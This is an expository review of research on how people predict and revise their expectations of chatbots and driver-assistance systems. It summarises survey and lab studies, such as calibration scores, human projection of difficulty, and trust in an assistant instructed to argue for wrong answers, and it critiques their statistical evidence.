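Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments in an online survey to find out how people generalize. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to logic puzzles.

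In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most answers didn't change people's expectations about the other question in the pair. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives people no reason to revise their expectations about arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and asked mostly about those. As a result, the full data set overstates how often one answer affects people's expectations about another.

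This seems to conflict with Kelly's trivia experiment, in which people who saw an AI do badly lowered their expectations on every topic. But they saw a score for 12 questions at a time, which is much stronger evidence of general ability than a single answer.

Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right answers did. For random pairs of questions, BERT's predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This may be sensible, since someone who already expects right answers learns little from seeing another. How hard the questions seemed also mattered. A right answer to a basic question about color was unlikely to affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

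People's revisions were regular enough for BERT to predict them fairly well. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4, which was given only ten examples, scored 64%.

People's inferences about a model can follow regular patterns and still be wrong. After seeing a correct answer to a calculation about household saving, respondents became more confident that the model could do a line of plain arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got the first question right and the second wrong. The same model correctly identified which position one soccer player ended up in after a series of swaps, but failed a nearly identical problem about another player.

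### Did the strongest chatbot mislead people most?

Vafa and colleagues then measured how well eight chatbots matched people's expectations. For each question, a person estimates the chance, b, that the chatbot will answer correctly. The chatbot earns b points if it is right and α × (1 − b) points if it is wrong, and the researchers divide its total by the highest possible score. A larger α penalizes unexpected errors more heavily and corresponds to a more cautious user, who relies on the chatbot only when b is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

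| Chatbot | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The estimates of b came from BERT's model of the survey answers, not from people who had used these chatbots. At the 99% threshold, the eight scores differ by only 0.013, and each rests on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score also counts moderate beliefs against a chatbot, even when those beliefs would never have led someone to use it. Someone who requires 99% certainty would not rely on an answer they thought 62% likely to be right.

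A person who gave every question a 62% chance would produce a similar table. At the 50% threshold, this person would score 0.57 for a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and 0.46 for one that is right 35% of the time. At the 99% threshold, both scores would be 0.38 or 0.39. GPT-4 may therefore lead at the lower threshold mostly because it is right more often, and hardly at all because people knew when it would be right. All eight chatbots are also old and much weaker than those people use today.

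### Harder for people, so harder for a chatbot?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation of how people generalize. They propose that people think of an AI as having a certain level of ability, as a student does, and judge its successes and failures by how hard the task would be for a person. This is human projection, which Bos and colleagues also saw in people's predictions about an image classifier. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model,

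perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). The model implies that people will expect an AI to do worse on problems they find hard. It also implies that a failure on an easy problem will lower their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard problem will raise them more than a success on an easy one.

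To test this, the researchers took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured their difficulty by the share of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly. Its accuracy was almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems, and it missed about a fifth of both the easy and the hard ones.

In the main experiment, 911 participants each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, which did not match its actual performance. The average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right, but participants were poor at predicting which problems ChatGPT would solve, and they would probably have been more accurate if they had answered 82% every time.

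Another 222 participants made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and these fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. People may project only part of human difficulty onto an AI, or they may project all of it but think the AI is very good at mathematics. The second explanation fits the estimates from the 10% of this group with the highest opinion of other people's mathematics, which fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT.

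Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw its result on another problem, and revised their estimate. In the researchers' statistical model, a success on a very hard problem raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both effects are in the predicted direction, but the second is fairly small.

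Projection may be reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that most users know very little about how a chatbot works or what its developer trained it on, so a familiar rule about people may be their best guess. The rule fails when the chatbot's pattern of errors is unlike a person's.

### Giving everything to Morgan

The researchers also tested whether projection leads people to use an AI for the wrong tasks. In each of 60 rounds, participants gave a math problem to either an AI or a random person, then learned whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten new problems of each kind. Readers can work out the last column of the table from these success rates.

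| Final choice | Expected right answers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| AI for high-school problems, people for grade-school ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for grade-school problems, people for high-school ones | 8.9 |

One group met the AI as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. The other group read a neutral description of a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and fewer made the best choice (55% versus 73%). Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that a humanlike presentation makes people project human abilities onto the AI more, so someone who sees Morgan beat people at high-school problems will assume it also beats them at grade-school ones.

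The groups had only 59 and 58 members, so the difference in full adoption was about 11 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less full adoption with the black box, but the black-box group did not make the best choice more often. The researchers concluded that many participants had not realized which problems were harder for people, so they labeled the problems more clearly and ran the study again. Their explanation is reasonable, but they came to it after seeing the data.

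The result also counts against the strongest version of the theory. More than half of the Morgan group settled on using the AI for only one kind of problem. Someone who projects fully could never do this, because they would expect an AI that does better at one kind to do better at both. After 60 rounds of feedback, most people had either found the pattern or never fully projected in the first place. Users of a real chatbot will probably get less feedback than that on any one subject.

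### Two ways to misunderstand a parent

In a field study, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at a different kind of projection, in which people assume that questions they find similar also seem similar to an AI. They used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, which matches each question to one from a list and displays its staff-approved answer. When Dewey picks the wrong match, it gives a good answer to a different question.

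Some of these mistakes look more reasonable than others. A chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half of the parents saw mistakes that other parents had rated as reasonable, and half saw equally useless but unreasonable ones. Parents' estimates of how often Dewey would be right fell 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones. Parents who saw the unreasonable mistakes were also less likely to ask for a link to Dewey (39% versus 49%) and less likely to use it in the next three weeks (1.3% versus 3.3%, or roughly 6 people versus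 15).

The parents' reactions fit the theory, but they don't show how well anyone could predict Dewey's next mistake. The researchers argue that parents read too much into the unreasonable errors, because Dewey measures similarity differently than people do and users rated most of its answers as very useful. The parents couldn't have known this from five exchanges, two of which had gone wrong.

### A contrary result

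*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) did not find that an AI's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues had expected this effect, which should appear if people judge an AI by human standards.

The 577 participants, all adults in the United States, watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. Each success paid $0.50. A bid had to meet a random price, so it made sense for people to bid what they thought the chance was worth. For example, someone who expected to succeed half the time should have bid $0.25.

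People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But which diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that may be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16).

This conflicts with projection less than it seems. In the mathematics experiment, one failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than one failure on a hard problem. With a $0.50 prize, a 5-point difference is worth 2.5 cents, but Anthis and colleagues had planned their study to detect differences of about 5 cents. Bids also responded only weakly to the demonstrations. The tool succeeded in 90% of demonstrations for the group that saw one error and 50% for the group that saw five, but the second group's bids were lower by the equivalent of only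 12 percentage points. People may have been bidding partly on their own ability to write instructions.

The average bid could also hide what people had learned. Participants who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams and managed complex ones should have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and those who saw the opposite pattern should have done the reverse. The two groups could then have the same average bid despite opposite expectations. The pattern was easy to notice because participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty. Comparing the groups' bids on each diagram would be a better test, but the researchers' main analysis compared only averages.

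Anthis and colleagues offer a related explanation. They distinguish *alignment*, how well a tool's pattern of success fits what people expected beforehand, from *clarity*, how sure people are about the pattern after seeing the tool at work. People rely on a calculator, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. On this view, people mind strange errors mainly when the errors make a tool hard to predict. They propose testing this by making some error patterns hard to spot, for example by linking errors to unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

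Prior knowledge of AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Participants who followed the subject showed no such difference. The analysis was exploratory, but the result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Dreyfuss and Raux ran their mathematics experiment in December 2023, when fewer people would have heard that a chatbot can pass a business-school exam but still miscount the letters in "strawberry".

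Even the full sample showed signs of projection. Before and after the study, participants rated how much AI in general helped them, and errors on easy diagrams lowered these ratings more than errors on hard ones did (p ≈ 0.04). People may therefore have drawn the inference without acting on it.

### Do newer models fail where people do?

Projection does less harm when a chatbot tends to fail on the questions that humans find harder. ChatGPT 3.5's failures on school mathematics in 2023 didn't follow that pattern. Studies of newer models have used other tasks, so they can't show directly whether this has changed, but most find at least some connection between human difficulty and the models' failures.

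The connection is strongest in everyday reasoning. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight language models short stories with the middle missing and asked them to choose the more plausible of two explanations for what had happened. People were right 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time, about chance, on stories it got wrong. Across all 160 stories, the share of models that were right had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who were, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of this connection may come from stories whose official answer is debatable.

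*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes similar failures, shared by people and models, in problems that differ by one word. Both could work out that some soup would get warmer, but did badly when the soup was on a table and would get colder. Projection should predict such failures well, but this doesn't help an overseer much, because the overseer is likely to make the same mistake and accept the wrong answer.

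People and models can agree even more closely on which broad types of task are hard. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of sentence by how hard they were to understand. The ranking for OpenAI's o4-mini had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking for people, and larger models generally matched people better than smaller ones. But a user can't predict which individual sentences a model will misread just from knowing which kind is hardest.

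Results differ for puzzles that require finding the rule behind a few colored grids. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared people with two reasoning models on 400 of these puzzles. The correlation between how hard a puzzle was for people and how hard it was for a model was only 0.30 to 0.34. Correlations between model versions were higher (0.49 to 0.82), although three of the four versions tested were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Seeing one AI fail on such puzzles may therefore be a better guide to another AI's failures than a person's own sense of difficulty.

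The wrong answers themselves were more humanlike. Both people and models tended to settle on rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. On puzzles that both got wrong, a statistical classifier could often distinguish people's errors from those of the weaker models, but had trouble distinguishing them from those of the two strongest. A person might therefore recognize the kind of mistake a strong model makes without being able to predict which puzzles it will get wrong.

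Chatbots sometimes fail at questions that people find easy, so people who judge difficulty by their own experience will wrongly expect them to succeed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words that more than 80% of people found in a word puzzle but that models missed more than 92% of the time.

More reasoning may also weaken the link between how hard problems are for people and how hard they are for a model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard problems from a mathematics competition were for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, using the model's internal activity before it answered. They compared these estimates with data on how hard students had found the same problems. As they increased the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the correlation fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.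 However, the estimates also predicted the model's success less accurately, so some of the fall may be noise.

A useful rule for predicting which questions a chatbot will get right can quickly go out of date. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares models' results on Dutch word puzzles with three human judgments on each puzzle. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, solved 79% of the puzzles that all three judgments got right and 31% of those that all three got wrong. A user who expected it to succeed on the first kind and fail on the second would usually have been correct. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three judgments got wrong, so a user who still expected failure on these would usually have been wrong.

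## Does practice with a chatbot correct people's expectations?

People can learn from a chatbot's answer only if they find out whether it was right. In recent experiments, participants learned within a few conversations when someone told them, but hardly at all otherwise. Daily users see far more answers than participants in most experiments do, so practice might correct their initial expectations, including rules of thumb that newer models have made obsolete, provided they find out which answers were right.

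### Five conversations with an advisor

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how an assistant's track record affects people's reliance on it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers.

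The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. Some participants also received ground-truth feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows the share of participants who then switched to the assistant's answer.

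| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 students) | One they were sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (same experiment) | One they were sure of and had right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
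| 4 (140 adults) | One they were sure of, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The third experiment gives the clearest comparison because the researchers randomly chose who got feedback. In the last conversation, the assistant always argued against a correct answer, which participants had been 95% confident in on average. Among participants who got feedback, 67% of those who had seen the assistant get four answers right let it talk them out of the correct answer, compared with 21% of those who had seen it get four wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that may be due to chance (p ≈ 0.35).

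Feedback made people respond to the assistant's record, but overall it didn't make them less likely to give up a correct answer. Averaged across the two groups, about 44% did so with feedback and 43% without. People who had learned that the assistant was reliable were worse off when it made a mistake.

Following the assistant was still reasonable. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each participant was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about the other two. Feedback therefore showed people in the first group that the assistant knew more than they did.

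This choice of questions also made the task harder for people without feedback. The always-right assistant agreed with them on the two questions they had right and the always-wrong one on the two they had wrong, so both agreed with them half the time. The main clue to a bad assistant was therefore the quality of its arguments. Outside the laboratory, an unreliable chatbot would disagree with people who know a subject well more often than a reliable one would.

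Participants did notice bad arguments. In the third experiment, some people received no feedback. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations, it persuaded 81% of them if it argued for the truth and 48% if it argued for a falsehood. But people who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

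### Trust that starts high

People's trust in the assistant was high from the start, although the researchers had expected them to be cautious at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those who talked to a human advisor. After the AI had given four correct answers, 90% adopted its answer, though the increase may be due to chance. When it had been right only half the time, the figure fell to 55%. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, the assistant's success showed no clear trend over the first four conversations.

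A good record may still add some trust. In the fourth experiment, the AI argued mostly for true answers in the first conversation, which are easier to defend, but about equally for true and false answers in the last. An exploratory comparison that accounted for this difference showed a rise from 74% to 90% (p ≈ 0.04).

All these percentages measure reliance. The experiments don't show how accurately participants could predict the assistant's behavior, because nobody asked them before a conversation whether it would be right. Afterward, participants did rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often it had said something wrong.

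| Average rating of how often it was wrong | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback (experiment 1) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Without feedback (experiment 2) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Even without feedback, these participants had some idea that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes, though they relied on all three about equally. In the third experiment, people without feedback did not notice this difference. People's reliance also didn't match their beliefs in the first experiment. Those who had seen the assistant get four answers wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them accepted its next answer. They had been only 21% confident in their own answer, so they may have felt they had little to lose by accepting the assistant's.

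People also didn't learn from feedback why the assistant was wrong. It had been instructed to mislead them, but participants who had seen it fail four times thought honest errors were about as likely an explanation.

Real chatbots are rarely wrong every time, and their developers don't usually tell them to argue for falsehoods. Participants had no financial reason to answer correctly, and in the first experiment their conversations lasted just over a minute on average. The experiments therefore can't show what someone learns from months of use, but they show that repetition alone doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

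### Expectations that carry over

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked people directly what they expected. In their experiment, 240 adults in the United States used the same AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel, and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel, and 90% on pictures.

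Participants completed the tasks in different orders, with ten rounds of each. In each round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

People carried their expectations from one task to the next. Someone whose last estimate on one task was 10 points higher than another person's typically started the next task 3 to 4 points higher. This could partly be because some people are optimists who give high estimates for everything. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's first estimate on the next, as long as the analysis left out their own earlier estimates, which suggests that experience with the AI mattered too.

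By the researchers' standard, a fully rational learner would carry no expectations over from one task to another, because the tasks are unrelated. This standard is strict, since people knew they were using the same assistant, and a system that is weak at one task may well be weak at others. How much people should carry over depends on how closely real AI systems' abilities are correlated across tasks, which an experiment with scripted answers can't show.

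Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers compared them with a learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. For this learner,

change in estimate = (result − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

where the result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen on the task so far. The number n₀ measures how firmly the person held their starting estimate, as if it rested on that many earlier answers. To find it, the researchers asked people at the start of each task how one right or wrong answer would change their minds.

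A Bayesian learner who starts at 50% with n₀ = 10 and then sees the AI get nine of ten answers right ends at 70%. Participants' changes were only about half as large as the formula's, and someone who took half of each step would end at 60%, far below the AI's actual 90%. Both learners would get closer with more rounds, but a user who moves on to another kind of task after ten questions would start it with an estimate that is too low.

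People who trusted automation more also gave higher first estimates, by about 8 points for each additional point on a five-point trust scale. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly expected more of the assistant too.

### Does it save time?

People also have expectations about how useful a chatbot will be. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one of these expectations in three studies with 2,691 participants. The tasks were small, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a review of a water bottle. In the second study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and a sample of 1,001 did them either alone or with GPT-4o.

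| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. They may have overlooked the time spent writing a prompt (49 seconds on average) and dealing with the reply (another 38). On the easier versions of the tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

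The third study, with 592 people, tested whether experience corrects this mistake. Some participants did two tasks with the chatbot and others did two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with it used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less with a statement that the tasks were faster to do alone, which was true on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI made people worse at judging how much time it saves.

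This result is weaker than the one about predictions. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale rather than estimating times, and the groups differed by only about a third of a point in the researchers' model. The comparison group had also just done two tasks alone, which may have shown them how quick such tasks are. The groups may therefore differ because working alone improved that group's judgment, not because the chatbot harmed the other group's.

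Neither group had much chance to learn, because the timer was hidden and nobody did the same task both with and without the chatbot. A person who spent 70 seconds getting a chatbot to fix a sentence couldn't see that fixing it themselves would have taken 60 seconds.

### Ratings that follow the sales pitch

Other people's descriptions can also shape what users expect from a chatbot. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Participants first read a web page about their model. A third read an accurate description, a third read a description of a stronger model, and the rest read a description of a weaker one. Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

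Before starting, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Using the models moved both groups' ratings toward the models' actual abilities, but some of the gap remained after three tasks. The description of the model made no significant difference to the quality of people's work, but the model's actual strength did.

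The quality of someone's work also did not predict how their ratings changed. Ratings rose when people felt that the model had exceeded their expectations, or when they became more confident in working with it. The second result is more informative, because the first is partly expected, since "better than I expected" and "better than I rated it before" are nearly the same judgment.

Quality may matter more than these results suggest, because it was hard to measure. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters (a correlation of about 0.30), though the human raters agreed with each other no better. Participants also gave their final ratings without knowing how their work had scored, so, like the users in Yu's study, they had to judge the model by how working with it felt.

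### What regular users believe

Interviews show which ideas about chatbots people still hold after regular use. For *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had regularly used chatbots to look things up over the previous year, and watched them do four searches. Most were highly educated, and many worked in design or computer science, so they probably understood chatbots better than the average user.

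Nearly all 16 participants knew that the chatbot's answers come from a language model trained on large amounts of internet text. But when they explained a particular answer, many described a database that the chatbot searches or filters. One participant said that the system calculates the probability of the next word, but then said that it "finds some corresponding resources in this database". Eleven were unclear about how the training data, the model and their own question combine to produce an answer.

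Someone who imagines a chatbot as a database will expect it to find a fact or report that it is missing, while someone who imagines a next-word predictor will also expect it to make up a plausible answer. The database picture has become more accurate since the interviews, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The version in the study did this and listed its sources, but most participants did not take the links as a sign that it had searched. Some had seen other chatbots invent links.

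Six participants compared chatbots to people, such as a junior assistant whose work needs checking. Some thought that chatbots want to please and so oversell their abilities. Only three knew that a leading question makes a chatbot more likely to agree, whatever the facts. Participants had also learned useful rules without understanding why they work. One had noticed that chatbots do better on common tasks, which gives users a testable prediction about where errors will occur.

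People who build AI systems also think of them in human terms. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who used tools in which several AI agents work together (*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*). The developers described the agents as a team with roles such as assistant and reviewer.

Comparing a team of AI agents to a team of people can be misleading. A human reviewer often catches a colleague's mistake because the two know different things, but two agents that run on the same model may share a blind spot. The developers had seen errors spread from one agent to the next and agents get stuck in unproductive loops, but they still could not predict when the loops would happen.

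### Why everyday chat teaches so little

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why ordinary conversations rarely provide useful feedback. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are unlikely to spot errors. The results of advice about money, diet or careers may take months to appear and depend on much besides the advice. An applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's cover letter was the reason. Some questions, such as why a friend is upset, may never get a definite answer.

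Partial feedback can also make people overconfident. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its user discovers only 5 of the 20 mistakes. If the user counts every other answer as correct, the chatbot will seem 95% accurate. If the user keeps missing the same share of errors, another thousand questions will make them surer of this estimate without correcting it.

Some uses of a chatbot provide feedback on its answers. Examples from Biswas and colleagues include running code, solving math problems, checking citations and filling in forms. Each reveals only some errors.

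| Use | What the user can find out | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Whether it runs and passes its tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Solving an equation | Whether the solution works when substituted back | Other solutions that the chatbot missed |
| Answering with citations | Whether the source supports the claim, if the user opens it | Better sources that disagree |
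| Filling in a form | Whether the form accepts the entry | A valid entry that is wrong, such as another person's birthday |

Programmers can therefore learn where a chatbot fails more easily than most users can. But they can't tell from a working program how long it would have taken to write without AI. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI tools slowed professional developers by 19%, contrary to expectations.

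Good feedback on one kind of task, like the results Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw after each of 60 math problems, also may not help people predict how a chatbot will do on another. Someone who spends the morning using a chatbot to write code that passes its tests has learned only about its coding. If they then ask it about a rental contract and carry their expectations over, as Biswas's participants did, they will trust it more about the contract too, and may not discover a mistake until they have a dispute with the landlord.

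## How do drivers' and pilots' expectations of automation change with use?

Drivers and pilots quickly learn how vehicle automation normally behaves. They learn much less about how it behaves in situations they rarely meet, and they tend to forget warnings about problems they have never experienced. Vehicle automation should be easier to predict than a chatbot because it does the same few things on every trip. Drivers also usually notice at once when a car fails to slow down, while a chatbot's user may never find out that an answer was wrong.

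Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car when necessary to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Partial automation adds lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. According to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by insurers, the driver must still watch the road because the sensors can stop detecting a vehicle beyond a hill or curve, and lane centering can stop working where the road has no visible lane lines.

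### True and false warnings

Matthias Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes a simulator experiment on how drivers' first ideas about adaptive cruise control (ACC) change with use. Each of three matched groups of 17 participants read a different description of the system. All 51 then drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks, using identical ACC.

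Participants also did a visual side task during each drive. Beggiato assumed that drivers who expected trouble would do less of the side task and watch the road more. This measure is closer to a prediction than a questionnaire is, because it can show what drivers expect before the system acts.

| Description of the ACC | Attention to the road | Trust and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, including its real problems | Drivers cut back on the side task before a problem could occur | Rose steadily |
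| Incomplete, leaving out the problems | Drivers cut back only after they had met a problem once | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Incorrect, including problems that never occurred | Drivers were less watchful for these problems by the second drive | Started lower, then rose steadily |

With experience, drivers given the incomplete description learned about the problems it had left out, and drivers given the incorrect one stopped believing in problems that didn't exist. By the end, both groups' beliefs had moved toward those of the correctly informed group.

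The second correction has a drawback, because drivers can't distinguish a warning about a problem that doesn't exist from a warning about a real problem that hasn't happened yet. The drivers who stopped believing in the imaginary problems were right, but they had covered only 168 km in total. The same evidence could lead drivers to dismiss a real but rare problem.

### Ten drives on one road

This seems to have happened in a follow-up study on real roads. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times within two months. This time, everything the drivers read about the system's limits was true.

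Learning followed what psychologists call the power law of practice, in which progress is fast at first and then slows. If it applies to a driver's errors, for example,

errors on drive n = errors on the first drive × n^(−b)

where a larger b means faster learning. Every doubling of practice then reduces errors by the same proportion. Someone who makes ten errors on the first drive and seven on the second would make about five on the fourth and between three and four on the eighth. The second drive alone removes three errors, while the four drives from the fifth to the eighth together remove only about one and a half.

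Learning, trust and acceptance all leveled off after the fifth drive, or 185 km and 3.5 hours of driving. Later changes were small, but a power-law curve never becomes completely flat, so the drivers may still have had more to learn. They also kept driving the same route, and someone who had leveled off on a flat highway might have more to learn in the mountains.

Limits that drivers had read about but not experienced tended to disappear from their mental models. The study had no comparison group that read the manual but didn't drive, so we can't tell how much of this was ordinary forgetting. Driving may have convinced people that the warnings didn't matter, or it may have failed to remind them. Either way, these drivers became more comfortable with the system while losing some of their knowledge of where it could fail.

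### What owners believe about their cars

Surveys of car owners cover much longer use, but most collect answers from each person only once, so they can't show how anyone's beliefs changed. They can still show which misconceptions people have after months or years of experience.

Some expectations come from a system's name. In its 2019 study, the IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five partial automation systems, without naming the manufacturers. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to take a nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others. The names misled people about which system they could use hands-free. Of the five, only Cadillac's "Super Cruise" didn't warn drivers to put their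 hands back on the wheel, because it used a camera to check whether they were watching the road.

Some regular users also overestimate their cars. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports an IIHS survey of about 200 regular users of each of three systems. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, though none of these systems can replace a driver. Many users said they had had to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected, so experiencing a failure had not made all of them cautious.

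These owners' comfort doesn't show how they expected the system to behave, since some may have expected occasional failures and trusted themselves to react in time. The differences between systems may also be partly due to who owned them, since most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and Autopilot owners tended to be younger. The survey also included only regular users, so it left out anyone who had stopped using the system after a bad experience.

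A later IIHS survey, *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), is more informative because it included a question with a right answer. Between August 2023 and March 2024, 1,260 owners watched a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other and said how they expected their own system to respond. The table shows how the systems worked at the time.

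| System | What lane centering does when the driver steers within the lane | Average time owners had had the car | What most owners thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off until the driver reactivates it | 21 months | It stays on |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Stops, and can restart once the driver has re-centered the car and stopped steering | 14 months | It stays on |
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | 13 months | It stays on |
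| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | 17 months | It stays on |

Most Tesla and General Motors owners were therefore wrong, and although most Ford and Nissan owners were right, they may not have learned this from their cars. Somewhat more Ford owners gave the right answer, but all four groups answered similarly, as they would if people were describing how they thought any such system would work. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people may be generalizing from other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, which stay on when the driver steers.

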